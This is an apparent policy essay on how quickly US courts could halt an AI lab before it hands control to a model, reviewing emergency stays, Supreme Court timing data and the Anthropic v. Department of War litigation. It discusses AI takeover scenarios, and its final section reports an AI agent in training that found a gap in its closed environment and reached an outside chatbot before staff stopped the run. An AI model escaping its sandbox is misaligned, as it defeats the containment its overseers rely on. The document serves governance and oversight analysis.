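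The lab would answer that losing an off switch injures nobody unless the model does something bad, and that the plaintiff has only renamed the same speculation. A cautious judge might agree. But an unsure judge could pause the handover for a few weeks without estimating the chance of an AI takeover or shutting down the lab's other work. This is probably a plaintiff's best argument, but it requires a specific decision to challenge and a witness who can prove that the decision is coming.

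## Appeals courts and the Supreme Court's emergency docket

A higher court can rule within hours on a request to lift a trial judge's emergency order, or to issue one that the judge refused. But in its 2024–25 term, the Supreme Court took a median of 22 days to issue a final ruling on such requests, excluding those about executions.

### Which orders a party can appeal

In federal court, 28 U.S.C. 1292(a)(1) lets parties immediately appeal an order that grants, refuses, changes or dissolves an injunction, including a preliminary injunction.

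Temporary restraining orders (TROs) usually can't be appealed, because they expire so soon. But appeals courts look at what an order does, whatever the trial judge called it. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), a federal judge in Massachusetts had issued a TRO that made the Department of Education keep paying teacher-training grants. The Supreme Court suspended the order by five votes to four, three days before it was due to expire. The majority treated the TRO as an injunction because it had many of the hallmarks of one, and because the government was likely to show that the judge had no power to order the payments.

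A lab would probably cite that ruling to challenge any TRO that followed a hearing or lasted close to 28 days. If the judge hears both sides first, plaintiffs get an order based on better evidence, but the lab has a better chance of getting a higher court to review it.

In California's state courts, an injunction that forbids something generally stays in force during an appeal, but an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires the defendant to change the existing situation. If a judge ordered a lab not to give a model control of its data centers, the lab would still have to obey while it appealed. If the model already had control and the judge ordered the lab to take control back, the lab might be able to suspend the order by appealing. Plaintiffs therefore have another reason to sue before a lab hands over control.

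### How judges decide on a stay

Under Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, a lab that wants a stay must normally ask the trial judge first. If the judge refuses, or if asking the judge first would be impracticable, the lab can ask the court of appeals. Three judges usually decide, but one can act alone in an exceptional case. The other side normally has ten days to respond, but the court can rule sooner if it notifies both sides first. A plaintiff can use the same rule to ask for an injunction that lasts until the appeal is over.

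Judges decide whether to grant a stay using the test from *Nken v. Holder* (2009). They give the most weight to whether the applicant has made a strong case that they will win the appeal and whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm without a stay. They also consider whether a stay would substantially injure others and where the public interest lies.

This resembles the test for a preliminary injunction, but now the lab has to prove irreparable harm. It might argue that each week of a halt shrinks its lead over rivals, which no later judgment could restore. That argument would be plausible for OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, which has a two-month lead.

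The lab can also challenge the plaintiff's standing again. In *Trump v. California* (August 2026), the Supreme Court stayed an injunction that a group of states had won against parts of a presidential order on elections. The justices granted the stay because they thought the government would probably show that the states lacked standing. A plaintiff who persuades a sympathetic trial judge that a future AI disaster is a concrete enough injury would have to defend that point again within days or weeks.

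Judges can issue an administrative stay within hours. On the evening of February 26, 2025, the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend a trial judge's midnight deadline for paying about $2 billion in foreign aid bills, and Chief Justice John Roberts did so that night. A week later the full Court refused to block the judge's order, but the deadline had already passed, so the judge had to set a new schedule.

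A judge can fix the harm from a payment that is a week late. But if a judge had ordered a lab not to hand control to a model, an administrative stay of that order, even for one night, could give the lab enough time to hand it over.

It is hard to predict when a justice will issue one of these stays. The justices have never published criteria for their own administrative stays (Vladeck, 2026, *245. Irreparable Harm, "Administrative" Stays, and the White House Ballroom*). The closest they have come is a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about stays from appeals courts. In 2025, Roberts declined to issue an administrative stay when the administration wanted to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board, so she kept her job while the Court prepared to hear the dispute in January 2026 (Vladeck, 2025, *182. Closing the Book on OT2024*).

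### How a request moves through the Supreme Court

A dispute over a new White House ballroom shows the usual steps. In April 2026, Judge Richard Leon issued a preliminary injunction against above-ground construction. The government later asked the Supreme Court for a stay. The dates below come from the Supreme Court's docket in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026).

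1. **Application.** On August 13, the government's lawyers sent the request to Roberts. Each justice handles emergency requests from one or more regions, and Roberts has Washington, D.C. For California, it has been Justice Elena Kagan.
2. **Response.** On August 14, Roberts told the preservation group that had sued to answer by noon on August 18, which it did.
3. **Reply.** The government answered the group's arguments on August 19.
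4. **Interim order.** On August 21, Roberts stayed the injunction until he or the full Court decided otherwise. A justice can do this at any point, including before the response arrives.
5. **Referral.** The justice can rule alone or pass the request to all nine, as usually happens in important cases. They confer through their clerks or by phone.
6. **Order.** Five justices must agree to grant a stay. They often give no reasons.

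No law sets a deadline for these emergency rulings. According to the Supreme Court's guide for reporters, lawyers can file after hours, a staff attorney stays in the clerk's office until the Court has acted, and justices can rule from anywhere. If one justice refuses, the applicant can try another. *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, compiled by Davis for the news site SCOTUSblog, lists 32 such second attempts that term. All of them failed, and the quickest took 38 days.

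Roberts's order took eight days and let construction of the ballroom continue. Vladeck argues that a temporary pause in construction causes nobody irreparable harm, since every building project has unplanned pauses. This seems right. A builder can resume work after a pause, but a judge would find it much harder to order the removal of a finished ballroom. The order therefore suggests that judges may not favor the option that can be undone. A lab could use the same kind of stay to continue a training run while the justices considered whether to halt it.

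### How long the justices take

Davis gives a mean of 36 days for all the term's requests apart from executions and second attempts. She also gives means of 21 days for requests from the Trump administration and 36 days for the rest. These figures can't all be right, because the overall mean must lie between the means of the two groups.

Recalculating from the case list in Davis's report gives an overall mean of 30 days. The 36-day figure matches only the mean for requests from parties other than the administration. The table leaves out six requests that the justices set aside for oral argument, such as TikTok's, and one that became moot. It counts a request as the administration's only if it was filed after Trump took office, so the means for the two groups differ slightly from Davis's.

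| Requests decided in 2024–25 | Number | Mean days | Median days | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except executions and second attempts | 49 | 30 | 22 | 26 |
| From the Trump administration | 21 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| From everyone else | 28 | 37 | 24 | 7 |
| From everyone else, without eight requests against one environmental rule | 20 | 19 | 15 | 7 |
| Executions | 49 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Other applicants waited about as long as the administration for an answer, except in eight requests to block a rule on power plant emissions. Power companies, states and others filed those eight, and the Court refused them all on the same day, after 79 to 85 days. Including them makes the administration seem to get answers almost twice as fast as other applicants.

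Seven of the 49 requests in the first row took a week or less, and four of those concerned an event that was already scheduled. Three of the four were about the November 2024 election, and the other asked the Court to postpone Trump's criminal sentencing in New York, which it refused to do after one day. Of the 49 requests involving executions, which also have set dates, 41 took under a week. The justices can work to a deadline, so a plaintiff who can show that a lab will hand over control on Monday should expect a faster answer than one who fears that it will happen sometime this year.

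All 49 execution requests failed, though, and the Court granted only two of the seven other requests it decided quickly. Quick rulings are often denials, as with TROs in the trial courts.

The Supreme Court Report's *Emergency Applications*, a tracker based on the Court's dockets, gives shorter times, with a median of 12 days for the 2024–25 term and 14 days for 2025–26, when there were 257 requests. These medians are lower partly because the tracker includes rulings by single justices, who are often quicker than the full Court. It also includes execution cases. Only 47 percent of the 2025–26 requests went to the full Court, and the justices granted about 8 percent of those they ruled on, so the median mostly reflects the time taken to deny requests.

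The speed also changes from year to year. Davis's *Is the emergency docket really for emergencies?* found that requests not involving executions or second attempts took an average of 35 days in 2016–17, 15 in 2018–19 and 14 in 2022–23. When the number of requests then rose from 25 to 53, the average doubled to 28 days. Several labs and governments filing at once during an AI crisis might face a similar slowdown, although the justices could handle the most urgent request first.

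Davis also found that disputes about business and economic policy took 51 days on average in 2024–25, compared with about two weeks for criminal procedure and civil rights. A case about halting a lab might well fall in the slower group. But the power plant requests pushed the 51-day average up, so it's a poor guide to how long one urgent case would take.

The federal government's position probably affects who wins more than how long the parties wait. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* (2026) counted 27 orders on the administration's policies in the year to January 20, 2026. The justices granted at least part of the requested relief in 24 of them. They left the lower court's ruling in place in 25 of 28 orders on other matters. Richard Re, a law professor at Harvard, told Bloomberg Law that such figures can exaggerate the administration's advantage,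 because its lawyers choose cases they expect to win.

Even so, a plaintiff who had won an order stopping the government from using a dangerous model should expect the government to make a serious attempt to have it lifted, with a good chance of success. The figures are less informative about a dispute between a state and a private lab, where the federal government might support either side or stay out.

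### A.A.R.P. v. Trump: an order eight minutes before midnight

Davis lists *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* as taking 28 days. The people who brought the case got protection in less than one.

In March 2025, President Trump used a wartime law, the Alien Enemies Act, to order the deportation of Venezuelans whom the government considered gang members. Two men held in northern Texas sued for themselves and others in the same position. On April 17, the trial judge refused them a TRO. Hours later, according to their lawyers, officials gave detainees removal notices and told them they would leave "tonight or tomorrow."

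The Supreme Court's *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025) gives the times of what followed on April 18, here in Texas time:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:34 a.m. | The lawyers asked the trial judge for a new TRO. |
| 12:48 p.m. | With no ruling yet, they asked for one, or a conference with the judge, by 1:30 p.m. |
| 3:02 p.m. | They appealed to the Fifth Circuit, arguing that the judge's silence amounted to a refusal. They also applied to the Supreme Court. |
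| Evening | In a related case in Washington, *J.G.G. v. Trump*, a government lawyer promised that nobody in the group would be removed that day but reserved the right to remove people the next day. |
| 11:52 p.m. | The Supreme Court ordered the government not to remove anyone in the group. |

The order came 8 hours and 50 minutes after the appeal. The justices understood that removals could begin eight minutes later. They didn't wait for the Fifth Circuit to rule or for the government to file a written response. They relied on a statute that lets federal courts issue orders to protect their ability to decide a case. If the men had reached a foreign prison, the government might have argued, as it had in another case, that no US court could help them.

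The Fifth Circuit then dismissed the appeal because, in its view, the lawyers had given the trial judge only 42 minutes to act. On May 16 the Supreme Court rejected that count, holding that the judge had been silent for 14 hours and 28 minutes and that silence for that long can have the same effect as a refusal when people face imminent and irreparable harm. The Court kept the protection in place while the case continued. It also held that about 24 hours' notice was too little, but did not decide whether the deportations were lawful.

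Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, disagreed on almost every point. The trial judge had told both sides the night before that the government would have 24 hours to answer any emergency request. Alito wrote that the judge was working hard on a complicated question when the lawyers appealed, 133 minutes after they first warned that they would.

Alito also thought the evidence was weak. Only one sworn statement gave any timing for the removals, and in it a lawyer relayed a detainee's account of what immigration officers had said. The government lawyer had reserved the right to remove people but had also said that no flights were planned. Alito wrote that this showed a possible injury but not a "certainly impending" one, a phrase from *Clapper*.

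The majority had the better argument about urgency. Later evidence in the case suggested that officials had driven detainees to an airport that afternoon and then brought them back. A judge who waited the full 24 hours for the government's answer would have ruled after midnight, when removals could already have begun.

This is probably the most encouraging precedent for someone trying to stop a lab from giving up control of a model. The justices acted overnight on thin evidence because waiting might have left them with nothing to decide. A judge could apply the same reasoning to an irreversible handover of control.

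But the detainees had several advantages that an AI plaintiff might lack. They already had a case in court, lawyers who knew the subject and a harm that would fall on identifiable people. Opposing counsel had also said that their client might act the next day. A plaintiff in an AI case could try to get a similar statement by asking the judge to question the lab's lawyers about its plans. If the lab promised to wait, the plaintiff would gain time without an order. If it refused, the refusal would be good evidence of urgency.

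The case also exposes a gap in the statistics from Davis and Bloomberg Law, which don't show how quickly the justices grant temporary protection. That speed matters most when the harm is hours away. Davis measures the time to the Court's final order on a request, and Bloomberg Law leaves out administrative stays.

### Illinois: a slow ruling that kept a halt in place

The Supreme Court took much longer to decide the Illinois National Guard case, but the delay helped the state. On October 4, 2025, Trump called 300 members of the Illinois Guard into federal service, mainly to deploy them around Chicago. Illinois sued, and Judge April Perry issued a TRO that barred the government from federalizing or deploying them. The Seventh Circuit let the troops remain under federal control but kept the ban on deployment.

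The early filings in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) came quickly, according to the Supreme Court's docket. The government applied for a stay on October 17, Justice Barrett gave Illinois and Chicago until October 20 to respond, and the government replied on October 21.

The justices then asked for more briefs on a phrase in the statute, which lets a president call up the Guard if "the regular forces" can't execute the law. They wanted to know whether the phrase meant the military or civilian officers. In a written ruling on October 10, Perry had concluded that it meant the military (The Star, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's military deployment in Chicago area, for now*, 2025), but the two sides hadn't addressed the point in their first Supreme Court briefs.

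On December 23, 67 days after the application, the Court agreed with Perry's reading and refused the stay. According to Dallas, in *Why Supreme Court reporters don't make early dinner plans*, the ruling came 36 days after the final briefs, the longest such wait among nine administration requests in the second half of 2025. The shortest was three days.

*Trump v. Illinois* (2025) confirms that the ban on deployment stayed in force for all 67 days the Supreme Court took to rule. Illinois could wait because it already had its order, whereas the detainees in Texas had none, and even one more day could have been too long for them. A plaintiff who had won a halt against a lab would likewise not mind a slow ruling, provided nobody suspended the halt in the meantime.

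The justices may also need extra briefs in an AI case, because the law would be new and the evidence technical. In the Illinois case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh favored still more briefing, and possibly oral argument, before deciding the broader questions. In a 2024 dissent that the Congressional Research Service quotes, Barrett urged caution in emergency cases that involve "voluminous, technical records and thorny legal questions." That caution could lead the justices to leave the trial judge's decision in place, whether the judge had halted a training run or refused to.

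The Seventh Circuit left a judge's halt on a Guard deployment in place. Another judge barred a deployment in Washington, D.C., but the appeals court there stayed that ruling, according to *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment* (Wise and Fischer, 2025).

### How quickly higher courts remove a halt

A dispute about Venezuelan migrants shows how long a court-ordered halt to a government policy can last before the Supreme Court lifts it. The government wanted to end Temporary Protected Status, a program that let the migrants live and work in the United States. *Application to Stay the Judgment Issued by the United States District Court* (Sauer, 2026), a request by the government's chief Supreme Court lawyer, lists the orders in the case.

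| Step | First halt | Second halt |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge rules for the migrants | March 31, 2025 | September 5, 2025 |
| Trial judge refuses a stay | April 4 | September 10 |
| Ninth Circuit refuses a stay | April 18 | September 17 |
| Supreme Court grants a stay | May 19 | October 3 |
| Time from ruling to stay | 49 days | 28 days |

The migrants won twice in the trial court, and the Ninth Circuit left both rulings in force, but they lost their protection each time. In October the Supreme Court said that the legal arguments and the harms had mostly not changed since May, so the result should be the same. Vladeck points out that the May order had given no reasons.

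Even so, 28 or 49 days is a long time in AI takeover scenarios. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, outside researchers need only a few weeks with a restricted Agent-4 to find the evidence that gets it shut down. A halt could therefore be useful even if the Supreme Court eventually lifted it, as long as people used the time to examine the model. But an order that only stopped training wouldn't require the lab to give them access.

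Higher courts can also suspend a TRO before it expires. On September 10, 2026, the Supreme Court issued a stay that froze one in a dispute about Missouri's congressional map. Vladeck (2026), in *249. The Language of Supreme Court Stays*, explains that the TRO stays frozen until the Supreme Court has finished with the appeal, even if the lower courts side with the people who requested the TRO. In practice, this settled which map Missouri would use in November. A lab that won such a stay would immediately be free of the TRO's restrictions, and the TRO would probably never take effect again.

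A ruling on one lab could also affect its rivals. The Supreme Court has indicated that lower courts must follow its interim orders in similar cases, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the justices lifted a halt on one company's training run because the plaintiff probably lacked standing, judges elsewhere would have little room to halt another company's run at the request of a similar plaintiff. If they left the halt in place and explained why, plaintiffs could cite the ruling in suits against other labs.

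## Whole cases timed from first filing to last ruling

The Pentagon Papers case in 1971 and the case over the 2000 presidential election, two of the best-known emergency cases in US history, each went from first filing to a final Supreme Court ruling in 15 days. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, the fullest example so far involving a frontier lab, led to an injunction in 17 days but was still unresolved after more than eight months.

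### Four fast cases

On June 13, 1971, the New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government sued on June 15, and Judge Murray Gurfein issued a TRO that day. On June 19 he refused a preliminary injunction, but an appeals judge kept the ban in place. On June 23 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, sent the case back to Gurfein for more closed hearings, and the Times went to the Supreme Court the next day. The justices heard argument on Saturday, June 26, and ruled 6–3 for the newspapers on June 30.

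The Times therefore couldn't publish the papers for 15 days, even though the trial judge refused the injunction on day four. The ban didn't keep the papers secret. The Washington Post began publishing from its own copy on June 18, and other newspapers followed while the government sued some of them one at a time.

*Bush v. Gore* began in a Florida state court on November 27, 2000, when Al Gore challenged the state's certified result, which had George W. Bush ahead by 537 votes. A trial judge heard evidence over a weekend and ruled against Gore on December 4. The Florida Supreme Court disagreed on December 8 and ordered a statewide recount of ballots on which machines had found no vote for president. The US Supreme Court stayed the recount the next day, heard argument on December 11 and ruled for Bush on the night of December 12.

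The stay did much to settle the outcome because it stopped the counting three days before the Court ruled. A state had to resolve disputes by December 12 to protect its electoral votes from challenge in Congress, and five justices held that Florida had no time left for a lawful recount.

In *Youngstown v. Sawyer*, the steel companies won the case, although the only temporary order they obtained was suspended the same day. On the evening of April 8, 1952, President Truman announced that the government was seizing most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night. Another judge refused them a TRO the next day. On April 30 a third judge, David Pine, issued a preliminary injunction, which the appeals court suspended that day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, without waiting for a full appeal, and ruled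 against Truman on June 2.

The government kept the mills while the case was pending, but the justices barred it from changing wages or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. A judge in an AI case could similarly let a lab keep using a model but forbid it to give the model new powers.

*TikTok v. Garland* took longer because Congress had set the deadline months ahead. Under a law signed on April 24, 2024, the app faced a US ban from January 19, 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok sued on May 7. The law sent challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so the case skipped the trial court. Both sides asked for a ruling by December 6 to leave time for the Supreme Court, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the law on that date. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it too on January 17, two days before the ban began. President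 Trump took office on January 20 and told the government not to enforce the law for 75 days.

| Case | Suit filed | Trial court | First appeal | Supreme Court | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers (the Times case) | June 15, 1971 | 4 days | 4 days | 7 days | 15 days |
| *Bush v. Gore* | November 27, 2000 | 7 days | 4 days | 4 days | 15 days |
| *Youngstown v. Sawyer* | April 9, 1952 | 21 days | Under 1 day (stay only) | 33 days | 54 days |
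| *TikTok v. Garland* | May 7, 2024 | None | 213 days | 42 days | 255 days |

Each figure runs from one court's ruling to the next court's, so it includes the time the losing side took to apply to the next court. TikTok's lawyers took ten of the 42 days in the last row to apply.

### Why these cases moved quickly

In all four cases, the plaintiffs needed almost no time to find out what had happened. The Times articles were public, Truman announced the seizure in a broadcast, and the TikTok ban was a published law. The government sued the Times two days after the first article, and the steel companies' lawyers filed suit within hours.

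The parties also had lawyers already working or could get them at once. Bush's and Gore's teams had been in court over Florida's votes for two weeks before Gore filed his suit. Nobody seriously doubted that a company whose mills the government had taken, or a candidate who was losing a recount, had been injured.

The main questions were legal, so judges could answer them largely from briefs. For example, they didn't need to know how a steel mill works to decide whether a president may seize one without a statute. The Pentagon Papers case came closest to a factual dispute, because the government said that publishing the study, which ran to about 7,000 pages, would endanger the country. The Second Circuit wanted more hearings on that danger. The Supreme Court avoided the factual question by holding that the government hadn't met the heavy burden of proof for censoring the press.

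That shortcut would hurt a plaintiff trying to stop a lab. In 1971 the government, which was asking for a halt, had the burden of proof, and it lost when there was no time to examine the evidence. A plaintiff who asks a judge to halt a training run also has the burden of proof, though it is lighter than the government's was, because the government was trying to stop newspapers from publishing.

Deadlines also helped, but only the election and TikTok cases had a fixed date. In the other two, both sides could see that delay was harmful, because a newspaper was under a court's ban in one and steelworkers might strike in wartime in the other. Even a date set by statute can be disputed. Two of the dissenters in *Bush v. Gore* would have let Florida try to finish a recount by December 18, when the electors met. A lab would probably deny that there was any date after which people could no longer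 control its model, and the judge would have to settle that dispute before deciding how fast to go.

Some justices disliked working at this speed. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented in the Pentagon Papers case, called the Court "almost irresponsibly feverish" and noted that the briefs had arrived less than two hours before the argument. In the TikTok case, Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but called his observations tentative because the Court had only two weeks. Judges would have more reason to doubt a rushed decision in a case about what an AI model might do.

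These four cases are also famous partly for their speed and importance, so they show roughly how fast the courts can move at their best.

### Anthropic's three-day ultimatum

The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War, which is why the case is called *Anthropic v. Department of War*. In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed the military "all lawful uses" of the company's model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

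On Tuesday, February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to agree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two threats. One was to label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, everyone affiliated with the department and all other agencies. The other was to invoke the Defense Production Act, which the President uses in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions.

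Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on Thursday. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Several agencies started cutting off Claude that day.

No court was involved during those three days. Anthropic was still negotiating, and a judge might have hesitated to act on a threat that Hegseth hadn't carried out. If the company had given in, there would probably have been no lawsuit. People who feared autonomous weapons or surveillance would have struggled to show standing to challenge a contract between two willing parties, much as the plaintiffs in *Clapper* did when they challenged surveillance.

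### An injunction in 17 days

Anthropic sued on March 9, ten days after the announcements and five days after it received the formal letter. It had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had used two procurement laws, and challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged everything else, including the social media announcements, in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

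The table combines the dated records of the two cases from companion pages in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Days since filing | Date in 2026 | Case in California | Case in the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 9 | Anthropic sues and asks for a TRO and an injunction | Anthropic asks for review of the label |
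| 1 | March 10 | The judge sets a schedule | |
| 2 | March 11 | | Anthropic asks for an emergency stay |
| 15 | March 24 | Hearing | |
| 17 | March 26 | Injunction, suspended for seven days | |
| 24 | April 2 | Injunction takes effect; the government appeals | |
| 30 | April 8 | | Stay refused, case expedited |
| 49 | April 27 | Ninth Circuit pauses the appeal | |
| 71 | May 19 | | Oral argument |
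| 171 | August 27 | Final judgment, mostly for Anthropic | |
| 200 | September 25 | | Decision against Anthropic |
| 218 | October 13 | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin got the case on the day of filing and met the lawyers by video for 21 minutes the next afternoon. She skipped the temporary restraining order and scheduled a preliminary injunction hearing for two weeks later, though the court usually requires at least 35 days' notice. The government had a week to respond. Lin ruled two days after the hearing.

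Lin then suspended her order for a week so the government could ask the Ninth Circuit for a stay. The injunction therefore took effect 24 days after the suit and 34 days after Trump's announcement, twice the often-quoted 17 days. In the meantime, one of Anthropic's partners dropped Claude from a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked the company what the label meant for them. Anthropic can still try to win back lost business, but a 34-day delay might leave a lab unable to regain control of a model.

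The government appealed on the last day of that week but never asked for an emergency stay, probably because the injunction restricted it very little. Lin's order restored the situation that existed before February 27, but it didn't make the Pentagon use Claude, and the Pentagon could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government then asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, and the injunction stayed in force for almost five months.

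On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the procurement law allowed. The government argued that she couldn't issue a declaration against the President. She cited *Youngstown* in response, because her order, like Pine's, applied to the officials who carried out the President's decision.

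The government also asked her to suspend the final judgment for a week. This time she refused, because the government had obeyed the preliminary injunction for over five months and couldn't point to any harm. A lab that obeyed a temporary halt might be refused for the same reason when it asked a judge to end the halt.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way

In its other case, Anthropic asked for an emergency stay late in the evening of March 11, and three judges refused 28 days later. *Two Courts, Two Postures* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) points out that the refusal came 13 days after Lin had called the government's theory "Orwellian."

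In its April 8 order, the D.C. Circuit declined to decide who was legally right. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called that harm "relatively contained" and mostly financial. They gave more weight to the military's need to choose its own AI suppliers during an active conflict, much as the Supreme Court had deferred to the Navy in *Winter*.

The judges ruled 170 days after agreeing to expedite the case. They heard argument in May and asked for extra briefs two days later. In June, Anthropic told them that the Pentagon had ruled on a request to reconsider the label. The court then merged a second petition from the company with the first, and the two sides were still filing briefs in August. A defendant can unintentionally lengthen a lawsuit by making new decisions while it is under way.

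On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's label of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

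The two courts were deciding partly different questions. Lin was reviewing a ban on all federal use of Claude and an order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain. Its judges noted in April that contractors could still use Claude in their work for other customers.

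But both courts also ruled on whether the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and fair procedure, and they disagreed. Neither disputed that nobody can fully predict what a large AI model will do, but they drew opposite conclusions from this. Lin reasoned that it is equally true of every company's models, and that Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has it. At the May argument, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They suggested that an unpredictable tool from a supplier the government didn't trust was enough of a risk.

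Deference to the military probably explains much of the difference. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but she looked closely at what officials had done. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, the official who had written the memo justifying it emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found that hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

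The D.C. Circuit's view of AI might help a plaintiff trying to stop a dangerous deployment if the government also wanted to stop it. The judges would probably let officials drop a model they considered unpredictable. The same deference would make it harder for an outsider to stop the Pentagon from using a model.

### What has happened since October

Both rulings can stand at once. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under one law, while Lin's judgment blocks the wider bans and the label under the other.

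On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on November 20. The government's Ninth Circuit appeal was open as of October, and the loser in either court could ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. A final answer in 2026 is therefore very unlikely.

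### Why an outsider would be slower

Anthropic was close to an ideal plaintiff. Counted from Trump's announcement, its court response time in California, up to the day the injunction took effect, was

0 days to find out + 10 to file + 17 to rule + 7 to take effect = 34 days

The company knew about the threat before anyone carried it out, because Hegseth had made it in person. On the first day, its lawyers filed six sworn statements and 27 exhibits. Microsoft, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, and retired military leaders offered briefs supporting it within three days. It had lost business and could prove it, so standing was a minor issue.

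Even Anthropic had to sue before it saw the four-page memo containing the Pentagon's reasons. It could still win an early injunction because Trump and Hegseth had explained the ban on social media. If they had imposed it quietly, Judge Lin would have had much less evidence of their motives.

Someone suing over a secret AI project would have no such posts to quote and would lose time before the first filing. The Australian government didn't learn of the Medicare breach for two to four months. A dispute over standing could add months more, as it did in Tamlyn Hunt's suit in Hawaii.

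Technical questions would also be harder for an outsider to answer. In April the D.C. Circuit asked whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivering them to the Pentagon. Anthropic could have its own staff explain under oath how its models work, but an outsider would first have to get that information from the lab, whose lawyers could fight to keep it secret.

Secret evidence was less of an obstacle in the TikTok case. The government gave the judges classified material that TikTok's lawyers couldn't see, but the Supreme Court was able to decide the case without it because the public record was enough for the government to win. A plaintiff challenging a secret training run would probably need the secret evidence to have any chance.

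The urgency of the threat could make an outsider's case faster than Anthropic's. Anthropic was losing money and reputation, so Lin could reasonably take two weeks to hear both sides. A judge would have good reason to rule sooner if an outsider had solid proof that a lab was days from giving up control of a model.

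## From a signed order to an actual stop

A lab willing to obey a court order could probably stop a model within hours of learning about the order, but someone unwilling to obey can do a lot of damage in that time. In March 2025, US officials handed over two planeloads of deportees to El Salvador after a judge had told the government to bring the planes back. Eighteen months later, judges were still arguing about whether the courts could investigate who was responsible.

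### Who has to obey

Under Rule 65(d) of *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an order binds people once they receive "actual notice" of it, whether by formal delivery or in any other way. An email to a lab's lawyers would normally be enough. The order covers the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else who knowingly acts together with them.

An engineer who knew about an order and started the forbidden training run anyway would therefore violate it, even though nobody had sued the engineer. A cloud company that kept running a banned model for the lab would probably violate it too. A careful plaintiff would email the order to the lab's main computing suppliers as soon as the judge signed it.

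A court order doesn't bind people who act independently of the party it names. After a Texas court blocked a federal overtime rule, a Chipotle worker relied on the rule to sue the company in New Jersey. Chipotle asked the Texas court to hold the worker and her lawyers in contempt, arguing that the Labor Department had already represented her interests. The trial judge agreed, but the Fifth Circuit reversed in 2019. By the same reasoning, an order against one lab wouldn't bind a rival building a similar model on its own.

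An order's wording also matters, especially for software. In a trade secrets dispute between two makers of eye-care equipment, a federal appeals court threw out part of an injunction because it was unclear whether that part covered two particular pieces of software (Linn, 2022). The trial judge had to clarify it.

An order to stop using Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would have a similar weakness, because OpenBrain could say that Agent-5 was a different model. Adding "and any model derived from it" might not help. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, and OpenBrain could argue that a model is derived from another only if it is copied from it. The judge would do better to forbid specific activities, such as letting any model direct the training of another.

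### How fast a willing lab can stop

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its closed environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

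OpenAI now has a faster central system, described in its *Control Room*, that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output is also supposed to stop if the system fails. The system covers the company's research computers, where the models in takeover scenarios usually are when people make the decisive choices.

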